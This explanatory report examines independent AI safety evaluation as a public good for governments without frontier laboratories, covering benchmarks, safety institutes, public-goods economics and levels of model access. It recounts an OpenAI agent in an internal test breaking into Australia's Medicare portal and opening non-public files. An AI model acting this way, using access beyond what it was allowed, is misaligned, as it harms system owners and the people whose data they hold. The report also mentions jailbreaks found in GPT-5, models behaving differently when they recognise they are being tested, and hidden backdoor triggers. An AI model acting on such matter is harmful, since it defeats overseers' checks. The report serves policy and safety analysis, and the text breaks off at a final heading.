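# AI safety evidence as a public good for governments without frontier laboratories

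## What AI evaluations tell governments, and why many want evidence of their own

AI safety evidence consists of the test results, incident records and research findings that people use to judge what an AI system can do and what harm it might cause. The companies that build the most capable systems design most of the safety tests, and they have far more access to their own systems than anyone else does. Nearly every government has to decide whether to buy, allow or restrict systems that it did not build and cannot examine. Some officials and scientists argue that these governments need evidence that does not depend on the developers. A further proposal is to supply that evidence as a public good, which one country can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can readily exclude a country.

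### Models, tests and institutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft a letter, write software or answer a medical question, and other firms and public agencies can build their own services on it. Few organisations can afford to train one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts (the UN Panel), reported in July 2026 that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in the previous year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of all these models. Many of the newest systems are agents, which plan and act towards a goal with tools such as a web browser, often with little human supervision.

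An evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The result may be a number, a list of weaknesses or a judgement about risk, and each is used to answer a different question.

The numbers usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to the UN Panel, the best models correctly answered 36% of the doctoral-level science questions in GPQA Diamond in 2023 and now answer around 95%. A health ministry can learn from these scores that models have become much better at hard science questions, but not whether a chatbot will give a nurse safe advice in her own language. The scores are also no longer much help in comparing the leading models, which all come close to 100%.

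In a safeguard test, the testers play the attacker and try to make the model do something its developer meant it to refuse. An input that succeeds is called a "jailbreak". According to an Australian advocacy release, EIN Presswire's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (2025), Britain's government testers had found several jailbreaks by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. One evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI was already patching it. Safeguard results can quickly go out of date because they describe one version of a product, which the developer may change the following week.

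A risk finding combines such results with a judgement about harm. The same release reported OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5 might give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Such a finding depends on test scores and on assumptions about who the novices are, what else they can obtain and how well the safeguards will work against them, so two competent teams could disagree about the risk even with the same scores.

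All of this assumes that the test measures what it seems to measure, and the UN Panel gives several reasons to doubt that. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Agents add a further difficulty because they carry out long tasks in changing surroundings, and good methods for testing this barely exist yet. A government that receives a favourable evaluation therefore needs to know how the testers reached it, and preferably needs someone of its own who can tell a good test from a bad one.

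AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and develop methods for testing them. Most countries do not have one. The policy analyst Rudra Chaudhuri, writing in the Hindustan Times in September 2026, traced the idea to the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. He judged the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to be probably the most capable in the world. It has partnerships with Google DeepMind and other developers. India announced an institute in January 2025 and was still advertising for a director in May 2026. Australia's institute opened in early 2026.

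### The argument for independent evidence

Evaluation counts as independent when its authors choose the methods, run the tests and publish the findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the resources. The case that governments without frontier laboratories need such evidence runs roughly as follows:

1. Most states use AI systems that foreign companies built.
2. Those companies design most of the safety tests and choose much of what they disclose.
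3. When a system fails, or somebody misuses it, the harm can fall on a country that had no part in making it.
4. A state that cannot check a developer's claims cannot set meaningful conditions on the system.

These states therefore need evaluation results from someone other than the developer, but this does not mean that every state must run the tests itself. Much of the disagreement is about how far results from another independent evaluator can substitute for a state's own.

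Few dispute that states depend on foreign AI systems. The UN Panel said that most UN member states rely on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". Large countries have this problem too. India is one of the largest AI markets in the world, yet Chaudhuri found no Indian body, public or private, whose sole job is to test the models that reach Indian users and offer independent assessments. He added that the Indian armed forces are considering AI for uses ranging from payroll to targeting, and that the seller should not be the only party to vet a system that may inform the use of force.

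The UN Panel's report describes an information asymmetry, in which developers know much more about their AI systems than governments do. Only developers have a full view of the systems they have built, and the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods. Some laws mandate disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Several leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define those thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation or outside verification. The Panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, where independent third parties assess safety, and concluded that assurance about frontier AI "largely depends on developer goodwill".

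Even an honest company may test only for the dangers it has thought of, in the language its staff speak. Governments have also had trouble getting answers from companies. In 2024 an Australian Senate committee complained of "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" by large technology companies, as TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reported. The questions were about copyright, personal data and the uses of the models rather than safety tests, so the episode is only indirect evidence, but it shows that even a parliament with formal powers of inquiry could fail to get an answer.

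Even if developers shared everything they knew, governments would still face a timing problem, which the UN Panel calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but research lags behind development, so by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act on it. Independent testing directly addresses information asymmetry, the problem of who holds the evidence, but it only partly addresses the timing problem because the product keeps changing while outsiders test it. A state that depends on the developer faces a longer delay, since it must wait for the evidence to exist and then for the developer to share it. The Panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and its suggested responses include harder tests in realistic environments and monitoring of systems after release.

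Harm can cross borders because people, including criminals, reach these models over the internet. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, wrote in its annual threat report of October 2026 that new threats had recently emerged "from the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The agency was warning about developers' own experiments as well as the usual worry, foreign hackers with AI tools. The UN Panel considers poorer countries more exposed to misuse because they have less capacity to absorb or counter it. Its example is a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money in a local language, a pattern that safeguards designed for other markets may not fit.

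At a discussion on AI governance during the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Rwanda's Prime Minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, linked governments' ability to check AI models to their ability to set conditions. He said that few governments have the means to judge a frontier model and that he expected this to remain so for years, and he warned that "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". The Rwandan outlet KT Press, which reported the speech, also quoted Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, who said African countries need not build frontier models but do need enough technical and institutional capacity to make meaningful choices about the ones in use on the continent.

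Nsengiyumva argued that a seat at the table, which international bodies like to offer as a remedy, is of little use if a country's delegate cannot tell whether a proposed safety standard works. Many countries do lack a seat. The UN Panel cited a United Nations count of 118, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Chaudhuri made much the same argument about India, which already has a seat in most of the relevant forums. Rwanda has an interest here, having offered to host shared testing for Africa, but the Panel found independently that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models.

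A government can impose a condition it cannot check, so the claim about conditions is too strong if taken literally. It can demand a warranty, or make the developer liable for damage, and leave the testing to the developer. Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, leaned towards this approach at the same meeting when he said that developers should carry responsibility when things go wrong. But liability applies after the damage is done, and somebody still has to establish what the system did. If the only detailed record is on the developer's servers, the claimant has to rely on the developer for evidence. An incident in Australia in 2026 illustrates this problem.

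### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, during an internal test that asked it to research public spending on medicine, an OpenAI agent got into Medicare's statistics portal and opened files that were not public. The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct what happened.

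| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a retrospective review of agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
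| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff come across the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw with its own penetration testers, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of the incident |

(Early reports gave the date of the break-in as 18 June, which it still was in California.)

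OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what its own agent had done, and about 29 more to tell Australia. It attributed the delay in telling Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, as Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* noted. OpenAI's security team had known of the incident for about three weeks by then, although there is no evidence that Altman did. The Australian government was also slow, and the AI Safety Institute heard of the incident nine days after the email. That afternoon, someone in the minister's office texted the agency's security chief to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. It had not, and he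 offered to get in touch the following week. The institute's general manager contacted him soon afterwards.

OpenAI reported that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records, and ministers called the impact minor. However, the email also described a way to make the server run commands without an account or password, which would have been serious in a portal with more sensitive contents.

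Australia could certainly have found the flaw on its own. Its testers confirmed it within five days of the email, and the portal was a legacy system, an obvious candidate for an earlier check. Australia could possibly have found the intrusion too, because Services Australia had server logs. Once it had OpenAI's account, it used those logs for a small independent check of whether the agent had done more than the company admitted. But the published timeline has no Australian entry between 19 June and 10 September, so it seems that nobody was looking.

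Server logs record requests, so Services Australia could not have used them to find the cause. They would not have shown what task the agent had, that it was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, or whether other runs had done similar things elsewhere. OpenAI found the incident by searching through what it described as billions of agent evaluation and training runs, records that no outsider had. Even a well-staffed institute in Canberra would have learned little by testing the products on sale, because the agent was not one of them. To learn in advance how it might behave, Australian testers would have needed access to an unreleased system, which only OpenAI could grant.

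Even the first public account needed revision. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that in September Marles described the agent's dealings with other government websites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, as "entirely normal". According to the timeline from the tabled documents, the agent had first tried to get non-public medical data from that institute and failed. The later account is more worrying, although the two are compatible, since a failed attempt yields only public information.

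The case is therefore excellent evidence for the claims about information asymmetry and harm across borders, but it is weaker evidence for having national model-testing laboratories than its fame might suggest. A duty on OpenAI to report promptly, together with a better-maintained portal, would have helped Australia most.

### Objections and replies

It is not obvious why Rwanda should test a model that the British institute has already tested, since a jailbreak that works in London also works in Kigali. British tests were of some use to Australia in August 2025, when it had no institute and campaigners there quoted the findings on GPT-5 in the national debate. For dangers that do not vary with place, such as help with a biological weapon, retesting seems unnecessary, and dozens of small institutes repeating the same tests would waste scarce staff.

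The British institute chooses its tests for British reasons, which weakens the case for other governments relying on it. Chaudhuri observed that tests designed in London or San Francisco poorly reflect the languages, markets and risks of developing countries, and the UN Panel reported that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages, those with little machine-readable text, than in English. A small state that relies on a large state's institute also exchanges dependence on a company for dependence on a foreign government. That government may have companies of its own to promote, and its experts also rely heavily on what developers agree to show them. There is still a case for dividing the work among countries, but each country needs someone to run the local part and someone at home who can read the foreign results critically.

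Governments may also have better uses for their money. In 2026 the Australian government told its agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should attend to long-neglected security basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Medicare portal case supports this advice, because a secure portal would have kept the agent out regardless of who had built the agent. The argument may be stronger in poorer countries. The UN Panel credits AI screening of more than 600,000 people in India with saving thousands of at-risk patients from preventable blindness, but only in combination with an existing care network that could treat them. A health minister might reasonably conclude that the next million should be spent on clinics.

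But the Australian advice was about defending networks, and patches don't fix a faulty system that the government has bought and installed. If a ministry gives patients a chatbot, somebody has to check whether its advice is good, or clinics will have to deal with the consequences. How much testing is worth paying for therefore depends on what the government uses AI for. A state that uses it to draft routine letters needs very little. Advocates have been slow to weigh the expense against the need: Chaudhuri's case for an Indian institute includes no estimate of its cost or of what else the money could buy.

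The last objection is harder to answer. A small state with strong evidence that a model is dangerous may still be unable to act on it. Even Australia, a rich country, lacked a law that fitted the case when it had a confirmed intrusion and a company that admitted to it. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Head Topics reported that OpenAI was not expected to face any consequences.

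But governments also need evidence to use their powers effectively, and Australia's response reflects this. On 10 November 2026 the government announced a new regulator that could penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report cyber incidents rapidly, while the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society promptly asked who would do this work. Much of the plan is still only an intention. The review behind the announcement recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) pointed out. The government has not published the review's findings.

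Some uses of evidence require no power over the developer. A government can decline to buy a system, keep it out of hospitals, or switch off a vulnerable service of its own, as Services Australia did on the day its testers confirmed the flaw. Better evidence directly improves these decisions. Market size matters when a government wants the developer to act, because a threat of penalties can influence a company that wants to stay in the market. Rwanda's market is small. After a bad test result, Rwanda could refuse a model for its own clinics, but it could hardly get the developer to change the model unless other buyers also refused it.

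## The economics of safety evidence as a public good

Few small governments can afford much testing on their own. A good set of tests may cost far more than it is worth to Rwanda alone, yet be well worth the price for sixty governments that share the cost. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s under the name "public goods". The name is slightly misleading, because many things that are good for the public, such as bottled water, are not public goods. Several of the things that go into safety evidence are not public goods either.

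### Which parts of safety evidence are public goods

A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. Together, these two properties define four types of good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, illustrates them with international examples.

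| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good (a cross-border oil reserve) | Common good (ocean fish stocks) |
| **Not rival** | Club good (a satellite network) | Public good (a stable climate) |

Real goods rarely fit one cell perfectly. The economist James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the pure definition "highly restrictive". A good can also change type when somebody makes a decision about it. A test report is a club good while a dozen institutes keep it to themselves, and it becomes a public good on the day one of them posts it online. With that caution, the components of safety evidence sort roughly as follows:

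| Component | Rival? | Excludable? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings | No | No | Public |
| Findings that institutes share only with each other | No | Yes | Club |
| Open-source test software | No | No | Public |
| Published test questions | Yes, once developers train on them | No | Common |
| Private test sets | Slightly, since any new holder may leak them | Yes | Club |
| Access to a commercial model on sale | Barely | Yes | Club |
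| Access to an unreleased model | Yes, if the developer can support only a few testers | Yes | Private |
| Expert time | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Compute (processing power) | Yes | Yes | Private |

Published findings are the clearest public good. When British testers publish a weakness in a model, an official in Kigali can use the finding without leaving any less of it for an official in Canberra. But institutes do not publish everything. National AI safety institutes have had an International Network since 2024, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) examined what its members could pass to one another. It placed detailed results from pre-release tests in a "gray area" because sharing them would build trust among the institutes, but an institute that did so unilaterally could damage its relationship with the developer. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*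 (2024) had noted that companies might not want sensitive model data to move freely between jurisdictions. The most informative results therefore tend to be club goods, and the companies being tested have some influence over who has access.

Published test questions are an odd case. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, classed a benchmark in general use as a public good, but their own model of how benchmarks lose value points to a different cell of the table. They wrote the power of a question to tell the best models apart as

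d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their models have already been exposed to the question. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches capability, so a question that is far too easy or far too hard reveals little. If a developer trains on the question, z rises and the question becomes less informative for every government that relies on it. Nobody can prevent this, because the question is public. That is the economics of a fishery. Testers can keep their questions private to slow the loss, but then they have a club good and must decide whom to trust with it.

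*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. A model on sale is close to a club good, because thousands of customers can query it at once but the developer can refuse a customer or a whole country. Early access to an unreleased model is scarcer, since the developer's staff can support only a limited number of outside teams in the weeks before a launch. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their trained parameters. One more download doesn't reduce anyone else's access, though testers still need hardware to run the model.

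Even when safety findings are free to use, somebody has to buy the expert time and compute needed to produce them. Both are ordinary private goods. A specialist who spends March testing a model for Singapore cannot spend it testing one for Kenya. Esposito and Zhang reported that professionals doing the hardest quarter of tasks on micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI work, earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than that for the easiest quarter. This is weak evidence about testers in particular, because the tasks included AI training as well as evaluation, but it suggests that governments would have to compete for the best people.

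### When a shared test suite is worth its cost

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should provide. Someone who buys a loaf of bread compares its price with what the loaf is worth to her, because nobody else will eat it. One unit of a public good serves everyone at once, so the right comparison is between its cost and what it is worth to all its users together. Society should keep adding units up to the point where

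MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MBᵢ is the marginal benefit to user i, or what that user gains from one more unit, and MC is the cost of that unit. For a project that one either builds or does not, the rule is simply to build if the users' benefits add up to more than the cost. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, gave a caveat that matters for poor countries: the condition assumes taxes that do not distort the economy. If a government's taxes discourage work or trade, a million spent on tests costs the country more than a million, and the benefits should usually clear a higher bar.

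In an invented example, a suite of safety tests costs 12 million to build, and 60 governments would each gain 0.5 million from it. The total benefit is 30 million, so the suite is well worth building. Yet no government will build it alone, since it would spend 12 million to gain half a million. An equal split would cost each government only 0.2 million, but a government that pays nothing while the others go ahead saves even that. If enough governments reason this way, the suite will not be built.

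This is free riding, and it is harder to stop in a large group than between two parties. If one side of a trade refuses to pay, the other can keep its goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that contributors in a large group cannot punish free riders by withdrawing without harming themselves. Within a country, the usual answer is taxation, but no authority can tax sixty sovereign states. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) classes AI governance with public goods problems and adds that, without a coercive mechanism such as taxation, the group gets too little of the good or none at all.

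Game theorists write the same dilemma compactly. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), each of n players chooses a contribution aᵢ and receives

uᵢ = λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) − aᵢ, with 1/n < λ < 1

λ is what each player gets back from every unit that anyone contributes. Because λ is below 1 but above 1/n, a player always loses on its own contribution, while the group as a whole gains from it. If the benefits of the invented suite were proportional to spending, λ would be 0.5 divided by 12, or about 0.04. A government that put in a million would get back about 42,000, while the 60 governments together would get 2.5 million.

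The example so far assumes that the suite works everywhere as delivered. Suppose instead that each government must first adapt it, for example by translating the questions and having local nurses check the answers.

| Adaptation cost per government | Gain left to each | Total for 60 governments | Worth building at 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 million | 30 million | Yes |
| 0.2 million | 0.3 million | 18 million | Yes |
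| 0.3 million | 0.2 million | 12 million | Break-even |
| 0.45 million | 0.05 million | 3 million | No |

The shared suite costs the same in every row, so whether it is worth building depends entirely on what governments spend to adapt it. Advocates of shared testing therefore need to know the cost of adaptation before they can claim that sharing saves money. Even if all 60 governments later used the suite, that would not show it had been worth building. In the bottom row, each government would gain a little by adapting a suite that already existed, but their combined gains would be less than the cost of building it.

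In the rows where the suite is worth building, governments can still fund it despite some free riding. With adaptation at 0.2 million, a government gains as long as its share of the building cost is under 0.3 million, so 41 governments could pay for the suite and gain even if the other 19 paid nothing. If each promises to pay only when the pledges reach 12 million, a government that holds back may lose the suite. Funding the suite would be harder in practice than in this example, which gives every government the same known gain. Real governments would gain different amounts, and each would have a reason to understate its own gain.

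Sometimes one party gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if it contains such a member. If the example included a sixty-first government, a large one that gained 15 million from the suite, that government would build it and come out 3 million ahead, and the others would pay only to adapt it. Britain may be in roughly this position, since it wants to know about frontier models for its own reasons and publishes some of what it finds. Blomquist and colleagues suggested that great powers could supply some AI safety in the same way, but warned that uncoordinated moves might also contribute to a race among them.

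A party that pays alone will stop when further spending no longer benefits it, even if others want more. Suppose a module for under-served languages costs 1 million and is worth 0.1 million to each of the 60 smaller governments, but nothing to the large one. The 60 would gain 6 million in total, but the large government has no reason to build it. This may plausibly explain why foreign tests fit local conditions poorly, without assuming ill will.

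A private supplier has a similar problem. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a benchmark producer captures only a fraction α of the value it creates, so it stops investing too early, at the point where α times the marginal value equals the marginal cost. Firms also gain from steering a benchmark towards what their own models do well. Nobody has measured α, which Esposito and Zhang list among the open questions, so the model shows the direction of the shortfall but not its size. The model also implies that the 12 million would be only the first payment, because as AI models improve, the old questions stop telling them apart and somebody has to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, because fewer people can write the harder ones.

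### How separate efforts combine

Whether a small government's contribution matters depends on how its efforts combine with those of others. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main cases in the 1980s, and Scott Barrett later used similar ones to explain why states solve some global problems and not others.

In the best-shot case, the largest single effort determines what everyone gets. Tests for help with biological weapons come close to this case, since one excellent evaluation is worth more than fifty mediocre ones. Test software and new testing methods also fit it. Blomquist and colleagues gave the example of formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. A small government loses little by leaving such work to others, provided that they publish it. It may still be worth paying a second team to repeat an important test, since the first team can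 make mistakes.

Each incident report adds to the value of the shared record. A report of a mobile-money scam in Kenya may warn Tanzania, and a report from Peru adds different information. Tests in different languages also add up, although each mostly benefits the countries that speak the language. Free riding does the most damage to goods like these, because each contribution is small and no large country can make up for the missing ones. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* found that useful commitments in games of this kind respond to the average contribution of the other players. But that result applies to players who can bind themselves in advance, which governments find difficult.

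Weakest-link goods are only as strong as the smallest contribution. Blomquist and colleagues applied this idea to AI safety as a whole, since unsafe development in any one country could endanger the rest, much as a gap in disease surveillance lets an outbreak spread. Among the components of safety evidence, the secrecy of a shared test set fits the idea best, because one careless holder can compromise the questions for everyone. Holders gain nothing by guarding the questions much better than the least careful member, but they do gain by helping that member or excluding it. States with weak computer security therefore have reason to worry about which the others will choose.

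The ability to read foreign results critically does not fit any of these cases. An analyst in Kigali with this skill mainly helps Rwanda, and work done in London cannot replace hers. Rich countries might pay for her training, but that would be aid to Rwanda and hardly a global public good.

### "Global public good" as a political claim

Scientists made the phrase "public good" prominent in AI policy because they were worried about catastrophic risks, a concern that had little to do with small governments' budgets. In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, held its third meeting in Venice. The host's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the participants. IDAIS's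 *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argued that states should recognise AI safety as a global public good because loss of control over advanced AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

The signatories wanted states to agree on emergency preparations, including registers of models, incident reports and tripwires. They wanted developers to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument that a system is safe, before deploying any model above set capability thresholds, and they wanted independent audits of these cases. They also proposed that governments and philanthropists finance funds for independent research. These funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. Much of this is addressed to states that have developers to regulate. The research proposal matters more to states without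 developers, because one of its aims is a method for states to check a developer's test results without exposing the developer's secrets.

The statement's argument is sound for catastrophes. If somebody prevents an AI-assisted pandemic, every country benefits and nobody can exclude Rwanda from the benefit. But the argument does not extend to everything a health ministry needs to know. Whether a chatbot gives safe advice in Kinyarwanda matters a great deal to Rwanda and very little to Norway, so the answer is at most a national or regional public good.

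Blomquist and colleagues took up the idea six months later. They recommended no specific policy and mainly asked what the framing would do, good and bad. On the good side, it explains why markets and single governments spend too little on safety, and so gives governments a reason to coordinate and to invest public money. They found three difficulties:

- **Shared responsibility against accountability.** If safety is everybody's job, the few developers and states that could do most about it may escape blame.
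- **Safety entangled with capability.** Work that makes models safer can also make them more powerful, so states may not want rivals to have it.
- **Development equity.** Safety rules might slow poorer countries' use of AI, or leave them bound by rules that others wrote.

Governments can pay for common tests and still hold a developer liable for what its model does, so shared evidence need not weaken accountability, though the worry that it might is reasonable. It seems fair for the companies that profit from the models to pay for the research, but this conflicts with keeping it independent of their money, which is why the Venice signatories wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund it.

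Testing is less entangled with capability than most safety research is. Blomquist and colleagues classed testing protocols as clearly separable from capability, but not evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) instead distinguished evaluation methods from the infrastructure for running tests. Sharing new methods might help a rival, because a good test gives its engineers a clear target and may reveal how to get the most out of a model, whereas joint work on infrastructure probably carries little of that risk. Cooperation will therefore probably help governments that need testing software more than those that need the newest tests.

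Climate policy is the precedent on equity. Developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industry, and the UN climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to address this concern. The parallel is closer for AI safety rules than for safety evidence, because test results alone restrict nobody. Evidence would raise the same concern if buyers or lenders began to demand tests that a poor country cannot afford to run.

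Other objections are to the label itself. Groups have applied it to different things: the Venice signatories to safety measures and ways of verifying them, the Manhattan Declaration of the same month to scientific understanding, and a Chinese report of July 2024 to the capacity to govern AI. Governments can therefore all endorse the phrase without agreeing to pay for the same thing. Blomquist and colleagues also cite critics who dislike its origin in the theory of market failure. These critics argue that the theory treats the state as a facilitator that steps in where companies have too little incentive, and that it obscures unequal access, as they think happened with COVID-19 vaccines. Samuelson's condition is open to this objection because it adds up benefits regardless of who receives them. A test suite could easily meet it even if nearly all the gains went to rich countries.

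A free good may also be of little use to people who lack the means to use it. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, made this point in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), where he wrote that "open" describes a system's licence and "public good" describes whom it benefits. UN bodies and their partners certify open software and data that meet a published standard as "digital public goods", and Marwala noted that no AI system had yet been certified.

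Control is separate from price and openness. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and asked who held design authority (the power to decide what to test and how) and who held infrastructure authority (control of the compute, data, funding and model access that the work ran on). Evaluators with only design authority never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and limited to well-documented projects, but the classification of goods would lead us to expect this finding, because compute and model access are excludable and whoever supplies them can withdraw them.

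## Getting access to the models

A government that wants to test a commercial AI model can use only the access the developer allows. This is usually a paid account with black-box access, which lets testers see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that this is too little for a serious audit. They were partly responding to the industry. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft of the EU's AI Act, Google had claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

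### What each level of access allows

| Access | What it adds | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Tests of the product as its users receive it | What the model could do without its filters |
| Extended queries | Larger samples, the model's written reasoning, the probabilities of its answers | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Safeguards switched off | The model's abilities apart from its safeguards | Abilities that no prompt happens to draw out |
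| Internal workings | Guided attacks, further training, study of what happens inside the model | How the developer trained the model and uses it |
| Pre-release versions | Findings in time for the release decision | Changes the developer makes afterwards |

The public interface gives the right level of access for many of a small government's questions. A health ministry that wants to know whether a chatbot gives nurses safe advice in Kinyarwanda should test the product those nurses will use, including its filters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and reflects how it behaves in practice.

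It is a poor level for finding dangerous capabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, pointed out that a product's guardrails can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on the number of queries can leave testers with too small a sample. Some simple arithmetic shows why the sample matters. If a prompt draws out dangerous instructions with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all miss them is

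(1 − p)ⁿ

If a prompt triggers a problem in one of every 10,000 attempts on average, testers who try it 1,000 times have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. They would need roughly 30,000 attempts with that one prompt for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

With extended query access, the developer can raise query limits and reveal the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. A tester can multiply these probabilities along a given answer to work out how likely it is, without waiting for it to appear. However, the calculation covers only that exact wording, and a harmful answer can take many forms. Testers also still have to guess which prompts to try. Casper and colleagues therefore considered black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears in the input.

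When a commercial product refuses a request, the tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained to decline, or was blocked by a separate filter. The developer can settle much of this by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. Tests on that version give a better idea of what a skilled attacker could obtain, and comparing them with tests on the public product shows how much the safeguards contribute. Charnock and colleagues warned that a malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to be selective about who gets access, which puts states with weak computer security at a disadvantage.

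White-box access lets testers work with a model's internal workings. They can search for weaknesses systematically using gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or in the model's parameters would change the output. They can also train the model further on a few examples to see whether a dormant ability appears, or look inside it for patterns associated with lying. Testers don't need a copy of the model for any of this. Under what Casper and colleagues called "de facto white-box" access, they can run whatever analysis they like while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. This weakens secrecy as a reason for developers to refuse access, although Charnock and colleagues noted that testers with deep access might still be able to reconstruct some of the design.

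Even complete access to a model reveals little about how its developer made it or what it has been doing inside the company. To learn these things, testers need what Casper and colleagues called "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. OpenAI's records of its agent runs, which revealed the Medicare portal break-in, are evidence of this kind.

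Evaluators need enough time with a model as well as deep access to it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the British institute, had no more than a week. In a week, testers can run existing benchmarks and try obvious attacks, but they have little time to build a new test or repeat one that failed. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer describe it.

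Testing a model just before release may be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that external deployment was no longer the important barrier for harm. Some evaluators want to test models during training. The Medicare portal case supports earlier testing because it involved an unreleased agent.

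Charnock and colleagues proposed matching access to the stakes, with black-box access for a minor update, limited access to the internals for a significant jump in capability, and full access when a release decision depends on the results. This seems sensible, but at present the developer judges how big the jump is before the tests have measured it. Deep access also does not make the results reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure results apply much beyond the settings in which the testers obtained them.

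### Agreements, credits and legal powers

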